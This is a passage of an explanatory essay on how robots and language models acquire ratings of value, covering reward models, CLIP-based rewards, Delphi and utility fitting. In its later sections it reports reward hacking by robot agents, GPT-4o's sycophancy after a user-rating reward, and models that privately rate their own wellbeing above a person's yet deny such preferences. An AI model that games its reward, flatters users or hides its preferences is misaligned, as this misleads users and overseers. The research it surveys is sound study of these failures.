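In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) uses a similar picture of the mind for a different purpose. He wants to define human values precisely enough that a machine could learn them from a person and act on them.

The usual definition of a person's values would be their preferences, meaning the choices they make between options. Sotala objects that this ignores the mental processes behind those choices. In one test, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who recorded only their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

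Sotala suggests that a value is a concept that covers situations in which a person used to receive rewards, and that now has a positive or negative feeling attached to it. A brain that learns from reward needs to group situations that lead to similar rewards, and he argues that concepts do this grouping. He cites a game-playing agent built by the AI company DeepMind. Researchers found that its internal representation of Space Invaders placed screens with similar expected rewards close together, even when the screens looked different.

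This supports the claim about grouping, but the agent valued only its score, so it doesn't support Sotala's further claim that some concepts become valuable for their own sake and keep their value after the original reward has gone. He thinks other concepts are instrumental and lose their appeal once the reward stops. In standard temporal-difference learning, every rating is instrumental. If the owner in the example above stops smiling, the rating of "tea" falls from 7 to 3.5 after one trial and to 1.75 after two, and the rating of "kettle" then falls too.

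Sotala and Byrnes also base value on different feelings. Researchers distinguish wanting, which drives behaviour, from liking, which is enjoyment. Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting. Sotala concentrates on liking, because it seems bad for a machine to promote a compulsion that someone wants to satisfy but doesn't enjoy. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Byrnes's choice is probably more useful for a machine that has to act, while Sotala's suits a machine that serves someone else.

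Such a machine would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. Its ratings would follow the person's values more than its makers', but its makers would still have chosen to count liking and not wanting. Sotala concedes that his framework isn't specific enough to yield new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as the desire to stop wanting a drug.

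In Byrnes's explanation of that case, a smoker can find the thought of a cigarette appealing and the thought of having that urge repellent. What the smoker does depends on which thought comes up and how strong its valence is. Byrnes doubts that reflecting on such conflicts must lead to one settled set of values, because each change of mind alters how the person reflects next. He has also replied to Michele Campolo, who proposes an agent that revises its own ratings.

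### When better concepts replace the old ones

A machine that attaches ratings to learned concepts may replace a rated concept as it learns. Darwin VII avoids this problem because its sensors are fixed. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called the problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that an agent's model of the world contains. If the agent's goals refer to the old ontology, they may not clearly apply to anything in the new one.

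Suppose the robot has learned "kettle" as "shiny thing that steams" and rates it at +3.6. It then learns better concepts that separate kettles, pressure cookers and steam irons. The old rating was right for most of what the robot had met, but the robot can't tell from the number alone which of the new concepts should keep it. If all three do, the robot will rate steam irons as highly as kettles and bring one to the visitor. If none does, the robot will lose what it had learned about pleasing its owner.

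One repair is to translate the old ratings into the new model. De Blanc does this by looking for a mapping between the old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. For example, if a pressure cooker behaves 70% like the old "shiny thing that steams", rated +3.6, and 30% like the old "cooking pot", rated +1, its rating is 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.82. This gives the robot a usable starting point, but two things can behave alike in most respects and still differ in the one that matters, such as whether the lid can blow off.

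A second repair is to relearn the ratings from the drives. Byrnes stresses that innate drives, unlike goals, are not built from learned concepts. So a robot's damage sensor and smile detector would still work after its concepts had changed, and temporal-difference learning could rate the new ones. This makes an ontological crisis less serious for this design than for an agent whose final goal is written in terms of concepts. The robot would still be badly informed while it relearned, so it could use translated ratings in the meantime.

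Relearning doesn't help with what Sotala calls intrinsic values, which persist after the rewards that created them are gone. For these he looks to the reasons behind them. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the narrower concept of ownership took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A machine that had stored only the rule "ownership extends upwards without limit", without the reasons for it, could not have worked this out.

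Sotala's proposed machine would simulate the person living in the new circumstances, estimate how rewarding they would find it, and infer how they would come to value it. That procedure could rate drugging everyone into contentment as good, so Sotala also requires the machine's actions to be acceptable under the person's present values. This check probably works for obvious cases like drugging. It helps less when the present values are stated in the old concepts, because the machine would first have to translate them.

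Byrnes thinks it is harmful to dodge the problem by redefining a concept so that its rating is always right. People who rate "religion" as good may do this by deciding that any bad example isn't really religion. A robot could do the same with "kettle", but the concept would then be less useful for predicting what kettles do.

### Whether valence represents value or gives orders

Byrnes bases his account on the brain, so evidence about human and animal valence bears on it. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends the philosophical theory that valence represents how good or bad something is, much as a rough impression of number represents how many things there are. He compares it with the rival theory that valence is a command about one's own experience, to have more or less of it.

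The difference would matter for a robot that rates the kettle −8. If the rating represents the kettle's value, it can be mistaken, and the robot can correct it by checking what the kettle does. If the rating is an order to have less of the present experience, the robot can obey by pointing its camera at the wall.

Carruthers's main argument is that commands are unnecessary. When someone bites into an apple, the brain compares the valence it expected with the valence it gets, and adjusts the stored value of eating apples. Some values are innate, such as the badness of tissue damage. Others come from association. For example, someone who gets sick after eating chicken salad may be unable to bear eating chicken for weeks. One can describe all of this in terms of value alone.

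He also argues that if valence were a command, it should appear in brain areas involved in planning movement or holding active goals. Neuroscientists find positive valence mainly in networks linking the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence mainly in networks that include the amygdala and the anterior insula. This is good evidence against the command theory if commands have to be near the brain areas that control action, though a defender of the theory could question that assumption.

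His third argument is that people sometimes can't stop looking at a gruesome accident, but an order to have less of the experience should make them look away. This argument is weaker because a separate mechanism could hold their attention, as Byrnes proposes for unpleasant thoughts that persist.

The findings fit the learning half of Byrnes's account well, since in both, the brain starts with innate values and uses prediction error to correct learned ones. They fit less well with his use of a single signed number. According to Carruthers, the brain can compare positive and negative valence and trade them off, but largely separate networks process them, so they don't lie on one dimension with a midpoint. Byrnes could reply that many systems contribute to his signal, which is only the last step before the brain keeps or drops a thought. If both are right, the zero point applies only to the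 final decision, not to the stored ratings.

There is also evidence that drives can override what a brain has learned. Rats normally dislike very salty water. Sotala reports that when researchers deprived rats of salt, the rats began to want the salty water before they had tasted it in that state. Temporal-difference learning alone couldn't produce this, because the salt had never been good in any earlier trial. A robot that relied only on its critic would need several trials to learn that a charging dock it had rated as bad was useful when its battery was low.

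Carruthers's argument gives limited support to claims about machines. He is writing about adaptive value, which evolution fixed by favouring animals that responded to it. A robot has no such history, so its ratings would track whatever is rewarded by the drives its designers gave it, including an owner's fake smile.

### How early vision rates an object

Albus's system recognises the kettle before rating it, but in people the two steps may overlap. Lebrecht, Bar and colleagues (2012) argue in *Micro-Valences* that even everyday objects carry a slight valence, although most research had used objects that evoke strong emotions, such as guns or roses.

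The preprint *Evaluation in early visual processing* used an artificial neural network to investigate how early in visual processing evaluation happens. Participants repeatedly chose their favorite of three ordinary objects, such as cups or lamps. The researchers used these choices to work out how much each pair of objects differed in valence. They then showed the objects to an image-processing network, whose first layer responds to simple visual features and whose later layers respond to more complex ones, and measured how differently each layer responded to each pair. For example, if two cups are close in valence and a third is far from both, a layer matches these valence differences when it responds similarly to the first two and differently to the third.

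The valence distances correlated with differences in the first layer, and neither contrast nor brightness alone explained the correlation. When the objects came from different categories, such as a cup and a lamp, people chose mainly by usefulness. When asked to judge by beauty, they again relied more on the visual features. Looks may therefore be enough to choose between two cups, but choosing between a cup and a lamp depends on knowing what they are for.

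The study used the network to measure human vision, and a correlation with its first layer doesn't show that the brain computes valence at that stage. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* points to a later stage. It reports artificial neurons that respond most to pictures people rate as pleasant, or to those they rate as unpleasant, and the pattern was clearer in a middle layer than in an early one. The two studies' results may differ because of the pictures they used, since emotional photographs vary in content far more than cups do. *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (2025) compared common image-recognition networks with people's judgements and brain scans, and found that the networks had limited success beyond simple visual processing.

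A robot's designers could therefore probably get a rough first rating from the features its camera system already computes for recognition. The rating would be closer to "people tend to find this pleasant" than to "this is good for the household". A polished steel kettle might score well even if it was full of boiling water. An artificial neuron that responds to pleasant pictures also isn't a preference, because an image-recognition network makes no choices. The neuron becomes part of a rating only when another system, such as Byrnes's critic, uses it to decide what to do.

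## Ratings learned from human judgements

An image-recognition network can come to respond to pictures people like as a by-product of learning to recognise objects. Designers can also train a network directly on human judgements, so that its output predicts how people would rate something. If that output serves as the reward for another system, researchers call the network a reward model. For example, the makers of a household robot might photograph a hallway in different states, ask people which they prefer, train a reward model on the answers, and use it to reward the robot for leaving the hallway in a state people would like.

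### From choices to scores

One person's 7 out of 10 may be another person's 5, so designers often ask for comparisons instead of marks. To turn comparisons into scores, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. If a hallway with the child's drawing on the floor scores 1.1 more than a bare hallway, the chance that a person prefers the hallway with the drawing is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)), which is about 1 / 1.33, or 75%.

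*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) traces the formula to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, who gave each item a positive strength instead of a score. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the drawing has a strength of 3 and the bare floor a strength of 1, the drawing wins 3 times out of 4. The score is the logarithm of the strength, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so both versions give the same chance.

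The scores give more information than a ranking. Suppose 75% of people prefer the dock to the drawing, and 75% prefer the drawing to the bare floor. A ranking implies only that most people would prefer the dock to the bare floor. In the Bradley-Terry model, each 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. The model adds the two differences to get 2.2, and predicts that 90% would prefer the dock to the bare floor. Designers can test this prediction by asking people to compare the two directly.

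Designers train a reward model on pairs that people have already judged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss that training reduces, which is −log of the chance the model gave to the option the person chose. If the model gave the drawing a 75% chance, the loss is 0.29 when the person chose the drawing and 1.39 when the person chose the bare floor. Each judgement changes the difference between the two scores in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. Choosing the drawing raises the difference by 0.25 units, and choosing the floor lowers it by 0.75. If three people in four choose the drawing, these changes cancel out and the difference stays at 1.1.

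Bradley and Terry's method suits a fixed set of items, such as players in a league, but a reward model has to score photographs that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory doesn't directly apply here, because a single network has to produce all the scores. A robot that learned from photographs of tidy and untidy hallways would still output a score for a kitchen fire, but that score might mean very little.

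### Distances without a zero point

Suppose the reward model gives the dock, drawing, kettle and stair edge the designers' original ratings of +6, +2, −3 and −9. If someone adds 20 to each, they become 26, 22, 17 and 11. The dock still scores 4 more than the drawing, so the model still predicts that 98% of people prefer it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states the general result that adding the same constant to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged. People's choices can determine the differences between scores but not where zero falls, so no number of comparisons can show whether the kettle is slightly good or slightly bad.

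Someone therefore has to choose a zero point. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons fix the scores once one item's score is set, so designers could include "nothing there" among the options and score it 0. They could also subtract the average score, a common step in training language models. "Bad" would then mean "worse than average", and a robot whose training photographs all showed dangerous hallways would rate the least dangerous ones as good. The choice can also change behaviour, as with the robot that did best by never finishing its tidying.

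The distances between scores are also less reliable than they seem. Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose one thing over another, not exactly how much better they think it is. If everybody would rather touch a hot kettle than fall down the stairs, no finite difference fits the data, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinity. Training keeps pushing the scores apart until it stops for some other reason. Unanimous judgements therefore can't determine whether a fall should be rated −9 or −60, and the robot's decision to dash along the landing depended on that difference.

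Near-unanimous judgements have a similar problem, which *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses. A small error in what the model learns about one comparison can greatly change its prediction for another. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time, but prefer C to B only 2% of the time. By the formula, they should prefer A to B 67% of the time. If the model learns 99.99% instead of 99% for A and C, its prediction for A and B rises to 99.5%. If it learns 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%.

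### Scoring a camera image against a sentence

Collecting comparisons for every new task is expensive. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried using a model already trained on pictures and their captions. They described the goal in one sentence and used the model to measure how well the camera image matched it. Earlier attempts to get rewards from such models had mostly needed a lot of extra training or elaborate procedures.

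They used CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. CLIP's training made the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions, as arrows would. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

reward = (T · I) / (length of T × length of I).

T is the list for the goal sentence, and I is the list for the image. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real lists are long, but this example uses lists of two numbers. If the sentence gives (0.6, 0.8), an image at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and an image at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by their lengths doesn't change the scores.

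Human judgement enters this method through the captions, which record how people describe pictures, and through the goal sentence, rather than through comparisons. The score therefore measures how well an image fits a description, whatever the description is. Changing the goal from "a kettle at the back of a worktop" to "a kettle falling off a worktop" would give the high score to the accident instead of the safe kettle.

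Rocamonde and colleagues first tried two simple simulations. With CLIP's reward, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart every time. Another agent failed to drive a car up a hill until they replaced the simulator's plain line drawing with a realistic-looking car and mountain. They then gave a simulated humanoid robot eight poses to learn, each described in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

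| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% each |

A run counted as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. One of the researchers judged the runs, and the team evaluated the version of each pose that CLIP scored highest, so the success rates probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet made it hard or impossible to stand on one leg.

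The appearance of the scene mattered as much as the pose. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in only 36% of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Only the largest of four versions of CLIP taught the robot to kneel, and the other three had a success rate of 0%.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried adding a second sentence for the neutral state, "a humanoid robot", to remove irrelevant detail from the score. They drew a line from the neutral sentence's list to the goal's, and gave more weight to an image's position along that line than to its other features. This brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels. However, the formula doesn't give neutral images a score of 0. If the two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, an image that matches the neutral sentence perfectly scores 0.8. A designer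 who wanted neutral scenes to score 0 would have to subtract that amount.

### Visual rewards on real robots

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to make better rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from real robots. Each model read the instruction, watched the video and graded the result from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (perfect). GPT-5 mini had the lowest average error of the general models, at 0.69 of a grade. A much smaller model that Lee and colleagues had trained for the job did slightly better, at 0.67. Errors varied widely between laboratories. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.28 on videos from one laboratory and 1.37 on videos from another.

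Training a model to recognise failure was difficult because collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that the robot seemed to stop halfway. Without these added examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

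They then used the grades to train a robot arm on two tasks that the models had not seen:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| The model that Lee and colleagues trained | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 80% and 90% differ by only two trials. The two models differ by much more, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding in simulation that more accurate grades lead to better robots. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also reports improvements on four real tasks, across two kinds of robot, with rewards from a specially trained vision-language model.

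The five grades measure progress but not harm. A robot that is told to open a drawer and doesn't move it gets a 1, whether it stands still or knocks the kettle off the worktop. A scale for household robots would have to extend below "no progress".

The wording of the instruction can also change the grade. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same robot video with about nine wordings of the same goal. In one case, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" got opposite grades. When the rewordings only replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave 15% of videos both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). When the rewordings switched between describing the action and describing the finished state, GPT-5.1 did this on 30% of videos and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%.

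These figures overstate the effect of any single rewording, because one disagreement among nine counts. Individually, about 10% of the rewordings that switched between an action and a finished state reversed GPT-5.1's verdict. The two models from *RoboReward* were steadier, at 3% for synonyms and 9% to 11% for the larger changes. They had an advantage, though, because Jeung and colleagues built their test from the collection of videos and the five grades used to train those models. Larger general models weren't reliably steadier than smaller ones.

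### How a robot learns to open the wrong drawer

Errors in a score matter more once a system starts to optimise it. Rohde and Di Paolo's agent evolved to raise its score while avoiding the lights. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports similar reward hacking with a visual reward. A vision-language model often signalled that a nut-assembly task was complete when it wasn't, and the agent learned to produce the scenes that triggered this false signal instead of learning to assemble the nut.

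A developer can catch this kind of failure by measuring the robot's success rate as well as its score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that this check would miss, because the robot got better at its task while getting worse in another way.

A simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that, judging by the title of *Robometer* (2026), learned from comparisons between recordings of robots. As a baseline, the same robot was trained on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. A "wrong drawer" result means the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

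| Reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would conclude that Robometer's reward worked. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test. Among the untrained robot's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot got nowhere, and those are easy to score. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

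Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the score while keeping the robot close to its original behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a smaller β lets training change the behaviour more. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and other failures 0.1, with β = 0.5. Before training, the robot produces 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. Multiplying these shares by exp(1.2), exp(1.1) and exp(0.2) gives 0.56, 0.42 and 0.84, and dividing each by the total gives 31%, 23% and 46%. Training can therefore make a bad outcome more common even when it scores less than a good one. Here, wrong-drawer failures become more common because they score far more than the other failures.

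To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues used a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to learn to stack the decoy. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The drawer result also appeared on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer openings rose from 8% to 24% of 120 trials after training with Robometer, but only to 10% after training with the simulator's record.

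They fixed this by redrawing the video before scoring each attempt, with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, and the simulated robot's wrong-drawer rate ended at 16%, the same as with the simulator's record. However, this fix works by hiding side effects from the scorer. A robot that knocked over the kettle on its way to opening the correct drawer would get full marks, because the redrawn video would show the kettle standing.

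### Delphi's grades for described situations

A household robot mostly has to rate things other than tasks it could complete, such as a visitor reading someone else's letters or a child feeding chocolate to the dog. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, grades situations like these from a written description. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) first presented the system, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. A user enters a phrase such as "helping a friend", and Delphi grades it as good, discretionary (up to the individual) or bad, with a short comment such as "it's rude".

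Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, Delphi's data contain a boundary between good and bad, because people judged most of the situations one at a time. But Delphi's grades don't measure differences within a grade, as Bradley-Terry scores would, so ignoring a friend's phone call and killing a bear for fun could both be "bad". A robot couldn't use such grades to decide whether a large benefit justified a small rudeness. The boundary is also partly blurred. Jiang and colleagues found the line between good and discretionary so unclear that they merged the two in one of their accuracy measures.

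Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements drawn from four existing datasets. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because a program produced some of the examples by rewriting others. For instance, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and marked the new sentence as one to disagree with. In a test on 1,000 unseen examples, Delphi's answers matched the human judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no training on this data. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training examples, which suggests that much of its ability came from the general text its underlying language model had learned from.

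Delphi also handles context better than a sum of separate ratings would. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. Albus's formula would need an extra input for each combination. But a robot would have to describe what it sees in words before Delphi could rate it, and the rating can't account for a toddler the description leaves out.

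Some of Delphi's verdicts are hard to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* asked it about spending various sums on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's makers conceded that it had difficulty judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Visitors to the website soon got it to make racist and sexist statements, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

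Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the sentences said that people *should* have the right. Some of the original errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of an unfair world, since many homeless people can't exercise a right to property. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

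### The charge of averaging

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the whole approach. Delphi can only approximate the moral judgements of the people who supplied its data, who were mostly educated, white Americans according to Jiang and colleagues. The paper also argues that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. A machine trained this way in an earlier century, for example, might have rated slavery as discretionary.

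Jiang and colleagues largely accept the description. They say that Delphi predicts what people judge and doesn't establish what is right, that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in its data, and that it isn't ready to guide decisions. They defend starting from many people's judgements, arguing that writing down general principles gives researchers more room to impose their own values. They take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns, and Jiang and colleagues tried this too. After they added training examples about race, gender and other social identities, the disagreements over human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

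This reply answers the charge that Delphi claims moral authority, but it is a weaker defence of using Delphi's output. A system that filters another machine's actions by Delphi's grades treats those grades as right, whatever Delphi's makers say. Jiang and colleagues themselves used the grades to steer a story-writing program towards more considerate endings. The correction for bias also reintroduces the researchers' values, since they had to decide which of the raters' patterns counted as prejudice.

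Averaging is also a problem for Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose half the members of a household want the robot to leave the child's drawing on the floor, and the other half want it put away. People choose each option 50% of the time, so both get the same score. The options would also get the same score if nobody cared, so the robot would treat a bitter disagreement as indifference.

### Whose preferences the scale carries

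A learned scale depends on its developers as well as the people who supply the judgements, because developers decide what to ask, whom to ask and which answers to allow. They wrote CLIP's goal sentences, the five grades in *RoboReward* and Delphi's three classes. When a system has several rewards, they also decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things its developers weigh when training the models behind ChatGPT.

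Users can become a third source. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of those models, with several changes, including a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users gave to answers. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the users' ratings probably made the shift worse. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

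Each user had truthfully reported liking an answer, but what people like as they read may not be what they would want from an adviser. OpenAI overruled its users' ratings in favour of its own written principles, which discourage flattery. That was probably the better choice here, but it made the scale reflect the developers' judgement more than before and the users' less. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that a single default can't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. On its alignment blog, it says that the question of which values AI systems should embody needs public deliberation.

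The same question would arise on a smaller scale with a household robot. Its manufacturer could hire strangers to compare photographs of hallways, let the owner give a thumbs-up after each task, or write the goals itself. None of these methods would directly record the preferences of a toddler in the home, who is most at risk from a hot kettle but too young to give ratings.

A learned scale can also contain a preference that none of these people has. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for answers in a playful "Nerdy" style, one of several personalities users could choose. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably in part because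 the developers reused the models' own answers as training examples. No developer, rater or user had asked for goblins. Researchers have since looked inside language models for other preferences that nobody trained for.

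## Ratings found inside language models

A language model could rate lives, money or policies in ways that ordinary conversations don't reveal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such ratings by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They then fitted a rating to each outcome from the model's own choices, whereas a reward model learns from people's choices. They conclude that large models have value systems that nobody designed. Many critics accept that the answers are consistent but dispute what the consistency means.

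### How the ratings are fitted

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", including one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented the model with two outcomes as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. They allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965. They started with random pairs and fitted provisional ratings, then concentrated on outcomes that had rarely come up and on pairs of outcomes with similar ratings. Comparing two outcomes with similar ratings helps more with the exact order than comparing two with very different ratings, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

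They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter. GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money show how this works:

| Sum of money | Answer when A is the money | Answer when A is the car | Share of choices for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) | 0% |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) | 50% |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) | 100% |

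At $3,000, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option it stood for, and averaging over both orders of the options counts this as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that is indifferent but has to choose will always pick the same letter. As evidence, they report that the averaging made the fitted ratings much better at predicting other choices. A fixed bias towards "A" could also explain this improvement, because it would decide only the close cases and averaging would remove it. Both explanations imply that the two options are close, so it matters little for the ratings which is right.

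Even with the order balanced, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and some contradict others. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible ratings, with a mean μ and a spread σ, instead of a single number:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a tidy hallway has a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6, and a hallway with a drawing on the floor has a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the language model should choose the tidy hallway Φ(0.8), or 79%, of the time. If both spreads doubled, that should fall to 66%. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate spread for each item, so it could fit the less decisive answers only by moving the ratings closer together.

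A program adjusts the 1,000 numbers, a mean and a spread for each outcome, until the predicted chances match the observed ones as closely as possible. The researchers then test the ratings on random pairs that the program hasn't used.

### More consistent answers from larger models

GPT-4o's ratings predicted 92.0% of these held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. On average, 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers about a pair favoured the same outcome. For the random model, the average was 58.7%, because 20 random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten.

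More capable models had more consistent preferences. The accuracy of the fitted ratings correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A model can rank outcomes consistently even if the gaps between its ratings mean nothing, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the gaps are meaningful, a gamble's rating should equal the average of its outcomes' ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The match was closer in larger models.

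Larger models also came closer to rating a situation by its likely outcomes, as a value function does. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If promotion is worth +1 and burnout −1, working hard is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The ratings fitted this pattern much less well when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work reduced the chance of promotion.

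The researchers then looked for the ratings in the models' internal activity using linear probes, which are weighted sums of that activity, with the weights chosen to predict something. Probes on a version of Meta's Llama with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) predicted its choices little better than chance. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted ratings. A larger network gives a probe more activity to draw on, which could explain part of the improvement. A probe's success also shows only that the network contains information about the ratings, not that the network uses it to choose.

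Newer models give equally consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted ratings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

### Ten lives for one

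The most disputed results are the exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each country surviving a terminal illness, and fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating of N lives = a × ln(N) + b.

Each country has its own a and b. The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country had the same rating as a given number in another. By this method, GPT-4o rated one life in Japan the same as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life the same as roughly ten Christians' lives. It also rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may answer that it has no such preferences when asked directly.

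The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to both a and the gap between ratings. Suppose a is 0.5 for two countries, and one life from the first rates 1.15 higher than one life from the second. Matching one life from the first country then takes exp(1.15 / 0.5) ≈ 10 lives from the second. It would take about 3 if the gap were half as large, or about 100 if the gap stayed the same but a were 0.25. A rate of ten to one therefore depends on how little the model's rating responds to the number of lives, as well as on how differently it rates the two countries. The researchers dropped entities whose curves fitted badly, but rates from well-fitted curves are still sensitive.

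### What the models thought they were comparing

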